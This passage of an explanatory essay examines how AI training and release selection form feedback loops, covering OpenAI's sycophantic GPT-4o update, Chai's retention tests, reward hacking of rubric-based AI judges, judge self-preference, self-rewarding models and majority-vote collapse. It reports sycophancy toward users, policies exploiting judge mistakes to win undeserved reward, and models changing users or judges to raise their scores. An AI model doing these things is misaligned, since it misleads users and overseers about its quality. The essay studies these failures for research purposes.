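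In the earlier example of two answering styles, A wins more approval from new raters, but B overtakes it once raters have got used to B. Suppose the developer has a finished model in each style and tests each on a separate group. The developer would choose A after a one-round test and B after a two-round test. Choosing by the two-round test credits answers with later reward, even though neither model's training did.

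The same thing can happen with a metric that doesn't measure approval. Suppose two models start with the same number of users, and each day the first loses 5% of its remaining users while the second loses 4%. After one day, the second model has about 1% more users than the first. After 30 days, even if no user's tastes have changed, it has 37% more, since $0.96^{30}/0.95^{30} \approx 1.37$.

### OpenAI's choice in April 2025

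According to OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the company considered user metrics when deciding to release it. Training had already used thumbs data as a reward, but the release decision was a separate step. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at the company.

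The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to continue conversations and validate users. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers had doubts and that it had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update despite those doubts because of favourable metrics and positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results looked good.

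HH therefore won partly on a measure that can reward effects lasting from one day to the next. The evidence doesn't show that such effects decided the result, and OpenAI hasn't published how long the test ran or how large HH's lead was.

Whether users came back also remained an important measure after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an October 2025 memo set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company watches whether people return because returning is a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People can also return because they have become dependent on it.

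### Chai's tests of retention

Two years earlier, a small companion-chatbot company described a more explicit search for retention in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company's app, Chai, lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot in the paper was a 6-billion-parameter model, very small and old by today's standards, fine-tuned on literature.

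Three reward models were trained on users' behaviour. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept a response without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. The chatbot wrote four possible responses to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The chatbot's own weights didn't change.

Most reward models first went through a test of about 12 hours, which measured the average length of conversations. Those that beat the previous best went on to a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. One 30-day test compared the three reward models with a version that had none:

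| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in requests for a new response | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

A company that selected for conversation length would choose the first reward model, which had the smallest gain in retention, while a company that selected for retention would favour the third. The choice of metric can therefore determine which model a company releases, even when every candidate's training stays the same.

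The gains in retention also grew over the month, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. Selecting releases over weeks can reward this growth, but a 12-hour test can't detect it. A small daily difference in the chance of leaving would also add up over time, so the growth doesn't show that the chatbot changed its users. The paper is an unfinished draft with some results still marked "X", so its exact figures deserve some caution.

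Other features can affect these metrics too. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%. A faster model might therefore score higher on an engagement test than one with better answers.

*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai, separates a model's initial appeal from its staying power. It approximates users' engagement after $t$ days as $\alpha t^{\gamma}$, where $\alpha$ sets the initial level and $\gamma$ sets how quickly engagement declines. If two models start with equal engagement but one has a $\gamma$ that is 0.05 higher, its engagement will decline more slowly and be about 19% higher by day 30, since $30^{0.05} \approx 1.19$. Selecting models on $\gamma$ rewards whatever keeps people coming back.

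Irvine and colleagues also planned to use new conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn. They called this a "data fly-wheel" but hadn't yet run it.

### Experiments that isolate selection

Krueger and colleagues tested whether adding selection to short-sighted training could change what a model learns. For selection they used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at fixed intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes the settings that control learning, such as the size of each update.

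In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best immediate prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next error. If that variance is greater than 0.25, a learner that minimizes total error over both steps will predict just above 0.5, even though predicting zero would give a smaller error now.

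The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. It can cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The test is whether a learner meant to consider only the current reward starts giving up some of it to increase later ones, so cooperation counts as a failure even though it earns more on average.

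Plain one-step learners almost never did so in either test. With population-based training, they often did, especially in large populations with frequent selection. The agents' own updates still counted only the current reward, but selection, which happened outside those updates, revealed the long-term incentive.

To find the cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer layer of ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusted the learners based on their total reward over an interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as one would expect if selection extends the horizon.

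Population-based training produced cooperation even when selection happened at every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before and is now being rewarded for it, so selection on current reward still favours cooperators. In a population of cooperators, an agent that switches to defecting earns 0.5 at first, and selection copies it. But the defector and its copy soon fall to −0.5, below the cooperators' 0, and selection begins to replace them.

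This correlation can mislead a learner even without selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, set to consider only immediate reward. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs with specially chosen starting conditions, but always learned to defect without them. A model under live training could face a similar correlation, because recent versions with similar habits helped create the code and expectations it encounters. Whether this matters in practice is unknown.

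The third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article a reader would click and displayed it at the top. Seeing an article increased that type of reader's interest in its topic, and how much readers used the service depended on how much the top article interested them. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners in separate copies of the simulation, with and without selection for accurate predictions every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

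With selection, accuracy rose faster, readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster, and interests also changed more overall. Better predictions might have caused some of these changes, so Krueger and colleagues compared learners with the same accuracy. Selection was associated with larger changes in both interests and the mix of readers above 60% accuracy, and with smaller changes below it. Only fairly accurate learners seem to have benefited from changing their readers.

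The researchers built the readers' susceptibility into the simulation, so it can't show how easily real people change. The results also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than the readers' interests did. The experiment does show that choosing the most accurate recommenders can make an audience change more, even though neither training nor selection explicitly targets those changes.

### How closely companies resemble the simulations

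Selection at companies is far weaker than in these experiments. Krueger and colleagues used populations of up to 1,000 learners in the prisoner's dilemma, and found that selection produced cooperation only when populations were large and the intervals between rounds of selection were short. OpenAI compared a handful of finalists. The news simulation has 30 rounds of selection in 300 steps. At GPT-4o's rate of about five major updates a year, 30 rounds would take six years.

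Looking only at the final choice of release may understate how much selection happens. OpenAI tests many small changes to training independently before combining them into an update. Cursor runs A/B tests on its harness, so it can select instructions that affect users without changing the model's weights. If companies keep whatever raises return visits at each of these stages, small effects can add up.

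Tests also need to run long enough to detect slow effects. Irvine and colleagues had to keep users on the same chatbot for 30 days, which they describe as difficult and expensive. Cursor can't test a checkpoint for a month if it replaces the checkpoint after five hours. It could give two groups of users models trained by different methods and let both models keep learning for the month. That would be much closer to population-based training, but none of Cursor's posts describes such a test.

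People also decide which candidates to release, and they can reject one for reasons the metrics miss. Naman Jain says Cursor looks for consistent movement across several measures rather than optimising any one of them. This helps when the measures fail in different ways, but if users have become less critical, acceptance, satisfaction and retention may all rise. In April 2025, OpenAI had human judgement that pointed to the problem, but its decision-makers gave more weight to the users' response.

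### The four questions for live training and selection

In live training, which is already used in production, users react to the model's outputs and those reactions quickly train the same model. If an output changes a user, the change need only last a few hours to affect a later judgement. It is plausible that changes last that long, but this has not been measured. The algorithm credits a suggestion with its own reward and generally not with later ones. If the reward depended on whether code remains in the project, the suggestion would also be credited for its effects on how the programmer reviews code.

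When a company selects a release by user metrics, it gives each candidate to a separate test group and chooses between them based on how the groups behave. A candidate can therefore affect its own result by changing its users, if the change appears before the test ends. This influence carries over to the next model if the company builds that model from the winner or keeps the winner's training method. Selection counts the later behaviour of users a candidate has changed towards that candidate's result, even if training scored each answer only by its own rating. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this effect in simulation. OpenAI chose HH partly on daily return, but no published test has separated users whom a candidate changed from users who liked it from the start.

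## AI feedback from a judge model that stays fixed

AI feedback means training an assistant on a judge model's verdicts. If the developer doesn't retrain the judge and the judge keeps no record of what it has read, the assistant can't change the judge's standards over time, as it might change a user's taste over a month of use. But a response can still influence the judge's verdict on that response.

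### From written principles to a reward

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early use of AI feedback at Anthropic, trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers first had a model criticise and revise its own answers to harmful requests, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. A separate judge, usually a model that had only been pretrained, picked the better answer according to a written principle drawn at random from a set of 16. One principle favoured the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

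The judge's probabilities for the two options served as the label, so a label could be a 70% preference rather than an outright win. Bai and colleagues added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data and ran reinforcement learning as usual. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared AI and human labels more directly. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels over the fine-tuned starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. When people compared the two trained models directly, they liked them equally. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

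They also tried leaving out the reward model. In this direct version, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is based on the average rating, weighted by the judge's probability for each number:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1. The developer then rescales the score to between −1 and 1.

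### Rubrics in current training

Much recent work replaces the single rating with a rubric. When every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first two, it earns 0.8.

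In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their best rubric method improved results on HealthBench, a medical test, by up to 31% over a judge that gave one overall rating. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several judges together as the reward and includes the spread of their verdicts in the training signal.

Developers' reports describe similar arrangements. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes the training of an open model in which programs checked logic and code. For tasks without a checkable answer, a judge model reasoned first and then estimated the chance that a response would beat a fixed reference response. Another judge marked research reports against a rubric, rating each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. Developers sometimes build the judge from a version of the model being trained. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the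 reward model began as a fine-tuned checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.

### A judge that starts afresh

A judge model's verdict depends on its weights and the text in its context. If the developer freezes the weights and starts every call with the same instructions and nothing from earlier calls, the responses the judge has already scored cannot affect how it scores later ones. Its verdicts on the same response may still vary at random.

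A fixed judge model begins each answer in the same state, as Carroll and colleagues assume a rater does. That assumption is a simplification when the rater is a person.

This holds even if the judge and the policy start as the same model. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, on helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint the policy started from. Training changed only the policy's copy of the weights, so the judge's standards stayed the same.

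Whether a model can influence its reward signal through training data depends on the pipeline. In Constitutional AI, the policy's starting checkpoint wrote the answers that the judge compared, so its habits could shape the reward model, as they can with one batch of human labels. The direct version removes this route because it trains no reward model. If a developer instead keeps retraining a reward model on AI labels for the latest policy's responses, the loop found in online RLHF returns.

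A judge with fixed weights would also let earlier responses influence later scores if a developer gave it a memory of past cases, or saved money by having it score many responses in one context. In a shared context, a florid first answer could make the next one look plain.

Worked examples in the judge's instructions could have the same effect. Bai and colleagues wrote their examples in advance, but if a developer replaced such examples every week with the judge's recent verdicts, the policy's earlier outputs would become part of the standard for judging its later ones.

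A model's outputs can also change the evaluator through the people who read them. Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long became harsh, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. To counter these habits, they tried rewriting the evaluator's principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and the answers seemed to improve.

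Some newer methods automate such revisions. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) distinguish fixed principles and rubrics written for each prompt from "self-evolving" rubrics, which change as the policy's outputs change. They warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops and cause the criteria to drift.

### How a policy profits from a fixed judge's mistakes

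*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and of AI feedback as biased but not very noisy. Reinforcement learning can find the responses that a consistent bias favors.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies checked the judge's verdicts but did not affect the reward.

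Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three checking models rejected it:

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
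| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even before training, the weak judge wrongly credited criteria more often than it wrongly rejected them. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. Wrong credits matter because the policy can learn to repeat what earned them.

Part of the rise in the share of wrong credits could simply reflect a fall in real successes. If the judge wrongly credits 10 new criteria at each check while the policy's real new successes fall from 15 to 5, the wrong share rises from 40% to 67%, even though the policy has become no better at winning undeserved credit. But this can't explain the whole rise, because the reward from the weak judge kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score on HealthBench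 also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving at the end of training.

The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size: accepting part of a requirement as the whole, crediting something the response had only implied, and matching the general topic instead of the exact claim. The mix hardly changed during training, as one would expect if the policy was finding more and more cases of weaknesses the judge had from the start.

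Using a better judge didn't solve every problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model's responses when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's without it. The trained model's responses were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Many criteria rewarded a response for including something, and gains on these criteria correlated with longer responses that made more claims. The correlation doesn't establish cause, but it suggests how a rubric can encourage length without mentioning it.

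A policy could also learn to write text that manipulates the judge outright, which would be another form of direct influence.

### Position and familiar wording

How a judge's errors affect the policy depends on whether the policy can control what triggers them. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four families of older open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A large model from each family judged responses by smaller models from every pair of families. Each of the four judges compared all six pairs in both orders on 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

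The judges chose the response listed first 77.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order, the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. A judge picking at random would change its choice half the time, so a higher rate means the order affected the verdicts.

A policy can't exploit a judge's position bias, because it doesn't choose where its response appears. The developer can also average the judge's preferences over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did. If a judge gives a response a 0.8 chance of winning when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. But if the judge always picks whichever response comes first, averaging produces a tie and the comparison provides no information about quality.

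The policy fully controls its wording. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each response was to the judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for responses from models in the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, so tokens from the judge's family were about twice as probable. Judges tended to favour the more predictable response. The researchers also controlled for length and overall similarity of style, but their style measure doesn't isolate features such as hedging, so it can't show whether a confident tone sways these judges.

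### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text or text from its model family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 scored its own responses 0.86 points higher on average than other models' responses, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. But GPT-5.5's responses may have been better, and the apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for confounding factors.

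One kind of control uses an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" score, meant to reflect a response's real quality, from the score the judge gives its own response. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that even with this control, a judge that can't answer a question may also be bad at comparing answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer for that reason.

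They therefore collected cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. On an instruction-following test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning on average, and other models' inferior answers about 32.7%. Only the difference, 4.9 percentage points, counts as self-preference.

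Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The remainder was often zero or negative, but larger Qwen models still favoured their own answers on several tests.

Awuni and colleagues measured judges' preference for their own model family, since no judge scored its own responses. They had different judges score the same responses. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62.0% of the available support, but judges from other families gave them 54.4%, so most of the apparent favouritism reflected quality. The Yi judge gave Yi responses more support than the other judges did (49.7% compared with 42.1%), though its figure looks neutral on its own.

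The extra support averaged 6.7 percentage points across the four families. On a subset of cases where two human annotators agreed on a verdict, controlling for that verdict didn't reduce the effect. Other judges don't always follow the pattern. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge favoured their own families by 3.80 and 2.63 points, while a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.78.

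### When self-preference would affect training

All these measurements come from evaluation, and none shows that self-preference raises a policy's reward during training. The likely effect of self-preference on reward depends on what the judge compares.

If a judge gives a bonus to text from the policy's model family, the bonus cancels out when the judge compares two of the policy's responses, because both receive it. It also cancels out in group relative policy optimisation, which scores each response against the average of its group. If the judge compares the policy's responses with a fixed reference from another family, the bonus may raise the recorded reward, but it does little to make training favour one of the policy's responses over another.

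The bonus matters more when a preference dataset mixes responses from different model families. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the judge picks the one from its own family 56.7% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for raters whose taste has shifted, the optimal policy's odds of writing that response rise by a factor of 1.31 when $\beta = 1$ and about 15 when $\beta = 0.1$.

A preference for familiar wording could matter even if every response comes from one policy, because some will be more predictable than others. Suppose that the judge is a frozen copy of the reference policy and adds $c \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to the score $r(x,y)$ that a response would otherwise earn. The optimal policy is then

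$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + c/\beta}\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $c = \beta$ and two responses are equally good, but one is twice as likely as the other under the reference policy, training makes it four times as likely. Training would therefore exaggerate the phrasing the model already favoured. This calculation is simplified, and Awuni and colleagues' evidence for such a preference is a correlation across families. Adding predictability to their statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, but that doesn't prove predictability caused the effect.

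In each of these cases, the judge was biased before the policy wrote anything, and the policy's outputs don't strengthen that bias. Training may push the policy towards outputs the judge scores highly, but $c$ stays the same. A self-reinforcing loop would require the next judge to inherit the policy's new tendencies, for example because the developer builds that judge from the trained policy.

### The four questions for a fixed judge

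The judge evaluates the policy's responses during reinforcement learning or, in Constitutional AI, compares answers written by the policy's starting checkpoint. These responses don't change the judge, so they can't affect later verdicts unless the developer lets earlier outputs affect the judge's context or criteria. If the developer trains a reward model on the verdicts, the starting checkpoint's habits can still influence its successor's reward through that data.

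The judge's verdicts train the same policy or its successor, so direct influence forms a short closed loop. When a response wins a verdict it doesn't deserve, the algorithm immediately credits it. Mahmoud and colleagues observed this credit accumulating in small models trained with a weak judge. Because a fixed judge's standards don't change, an earlier response can't receive credit for changing them.

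## AI feedback and training data that come from the model's own line

A model's line consists of its earlier checkpoints, its successors and any other models trained on their text. If the developer updates the judge model along with the assistant, builds each new judge from the assistant's latest checkpoint, or trains the judge on the assistant's outputs, each round of training can change both the assistant and the standard used to score it. Even when the judge stays the same, the assistant's outputs can become example answers for its successor.

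### A model that scores its own answers

The best-known early version is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which one model both writes and judges the answers. The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, now several generations old. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 example answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model had written the scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each round of self-rewarding then went as follows:

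1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each response out of 5 under written criteria. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair, unless they tied.
5. DPO trained the model on these pairs, and the updated model wrote and scored the responses for the next round.

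The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The researchers stopped there:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Length of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

(Length is relative to the first row. GPT-4 judged the wins.)

The model seems to have become a better judge of other answers as it learned to write its own, although the new data contained no examples of judging. Most of the improvement came from the earlier human-checked examples, which raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding added 3 points. The test contained roughly 1,400 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about one point, and the gain from any single round is uncertain.

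The longer responses may explain some of the wins, since judges often favour length. The scoring criteria gave points for comprehensive answers, so a model trained on its own scores could learn to write more. Yuan and colleagues also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and saw the same improvement. They didn't study whether the model was exploiting its own scoring, and they expected the gains to level off eventually.

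The training was also less self-contained than its name suggests. During each round, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used Claude 2, another company's model, to decide when to stop training. A checkpoint whose responses scored well only by its own judgment would have had trouble passing this test.

### How a moving judge compounds a preference

A simplified version makes it possible to calculate what updating the judge adds. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, and each round also uses the current policy as the reference for the drift penalty. If a round of training reaches its exact optimum, the next policy is

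$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the original model is twice as likely to write one response as another. The odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1 after one round, 16:1 after two, and 256:1 after three. If the judge had stayed frozen as the original model while the policy kept training from its latest version, each round would have doubled the odds, reaching 16:1 after three. A judge that is updated with the policy multiplies the odds by more each round because its scores reflect the policy's last change.

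This improves the model only if its most likely response was good. Making a model more consistent removes occasional errors on problems it usually solves, but it also makes its usual mistakes permanent. Yuan and colleagues' judge scored responses against fixed written criteria, so its preferences may not have compounded this quickly.

### Training on majority votes

Questions with short answers allow a simpler kind of self-judgement. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward, the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

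Training a model towards its own most common answers can produce a real improvement that soon runs out. Suppose that on seven of ten questions the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other three it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. Its average accuracy is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$. Once training has made it give its most common answer every time, accuracy is 0.70. Its answers to each question are now always the same, so comparing them cannot reveal that it gets three questions wrong.

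*From the Inside Out* (2026) shows a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B trained on math competition problems. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster in training with majority voting than in training with the correct answers. With majority voting, agreement soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

With longer training, performance can fall rather than level off. The proof considers one question at a time, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so it may learn a single answer that wins every vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. By step 846, the model was answering 0 to unrelated problems and earning the full reward because all its attempts agreed. In one case, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its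 final answer.

These step counts come from different models and datasets, so they don't show how long the gains generally last. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also reports that majority-vote training can help at first and then collapse. It describes safeguards such as checking agreement across related questions, using a teacher model that updates slowly, and intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. These safeguards make mistakes take hold more slowly, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

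### Judges updated alongside the policy

A developer can also keep the judge and the policy as separate models and update both. This is done partly because a fixed judge becomes less suited to evaluating the policy as the policy changes. In *NOVER* (2025), the reward was based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. When a fixed model computed the perplexity, the policy drifted into either endless garbled reasoning or almost none. Updating that model to match the policy greatly reduced both problems, although training still occasionally broke down.

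The result depends heavily on how the reward model gets its new labels. Wang and colleagues' reward model improved slightly when it graded the policy's responses against its expected score for each prompt. They also tried two simpler ways of grading. Using the plain average of each group's scores instead lowered the reward model's accuracy from 76% to about 69%. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest left it at about 76%. They point out that this pairing forces a gap between two responses even if both are right, so the reward model learns to rely on superficial differences.

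They also trained a fresh policy with the finished reward model. It did slightly better than the policy that had trained alongside the reward model, so the improvement didn't depend on the two models continuing to change together.

The reward model in Huang and colleagues' method reads both the response and the policy's internal activations, the numbers the policy computes while processing that text. It gives the activations more weight as training goes on, so the same text can earn a different reward after the policy has changed. Another term in the loss spreads out the scores within each group of responses, whether or not those scores are accurate. Huang and colleagues report better results and less over-optimisation than with an ordinary reward model. They don't report the policy exploiting the activation input, but it gives the policy a way to affect its reward without changing the text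 of its response.

A judge can also train on its own verdicts with no policy involved. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines a judge's current preferences with an average of its past labels and rewards new verdicts that agree with the result. The average should damp sudden changes, but it gives more weight to any error the judge has made from the start.

Self-judgement can fail even when the standard doesn't move. In *RLVP* (2026), the policy also served as the critic, checking the record of an agent's work for broken rules. It noticed obvious violations but almost never caught the agent overwriting a file it hadn't read. On tasks where every attempt failed, rewards from a rule checked by a program worked in every run, while rewards from the critic didn't work. A frozen copy of the critic failed in the same way. *RLVP* attributes the failure to the critic's false-alarm rate of about 6%, which freezing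 does not reduce.

Each of the more successful cases had a check on the model from outside the loop, such as human rankings, known answers or a program. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tries to provide such a check for writing that has no correct answer. It trains a critic partly on whether its advice leads the policy to a better revision, as scored by a judge prompted for the purpose. How well this works depends on the judge. If the judge overrates long answers, the critic and policy can both score higher by making answers longer.

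### OpenAI's goblins

The most detailed account of a production case is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains how several generations of its models developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked them to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found the increases alarming.

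Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced many of them to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses the model had generated for the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with the two creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

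That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread. As mentions rose in responses with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. For example, if the rate with the instructions tripled from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, the rate without them might have gone from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. OpenAI concluded that training had transferred the habit from one setting to the other.

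The company then found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found other overused creature words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The company describes a feedback loop in which training rewarded a playful style, some rewarded responses contained these words, and the model then used them more often. Some of its responses became fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit.

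OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Staff noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the mentions.

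### Through the reward or around it

The goblin loop, as OpenAI describes it, seems to have bypassed the reward signal. The reward favoured creature words, so the model used them more. Responses containing these words then reached the next model through supervised fine-tuning, where no evaluator scores the model's output. OpenAI gives no indication that these responses strengthened the reward's preference for goblins.

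When each new model learns from the last one's outputs, a habit can grow from one generation to the next even if the reward's preference for it stays the same. Suppose that a fine-tuned model mentions a goblin in 1% of responses, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that reinforcement learning doubles the odds. If the developer trains each new fine-tuned model on examples that earlier models didn't affect, the odds after reinforcement learning will be 2 to 99 every time, or about 2% of responses. If each new fine-tuned model instead learns to imitate the last model perfectly, the odds will reach 8 to 99 after three generations, or about 7.5%. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this growth because it measures drift from the latest fine-tuned model, which already has the habit.

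Two missing facts could change this reading. OpenAI's post doesn't say what produced the Nerdy reward. If it came from a reward model or judge trained on responses from the same line, goblin mentions in earlier models' responses could have shaped it. The post also says that rewarded outputs can be reused in preference data, where they could influence a later reward, but it reports finding them only in the fine-tuning data.

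OpenAI also does not say how much the reused responses contributed to GPT-5.5's habit. The model could have acquired it from those responses, from the Nerdy reward if that was still part of its training, or from both. Training one copy of the model with the reused responses and another without them would separate the two causes, but OpenAI describes no such test.

### A judge's preference for related models

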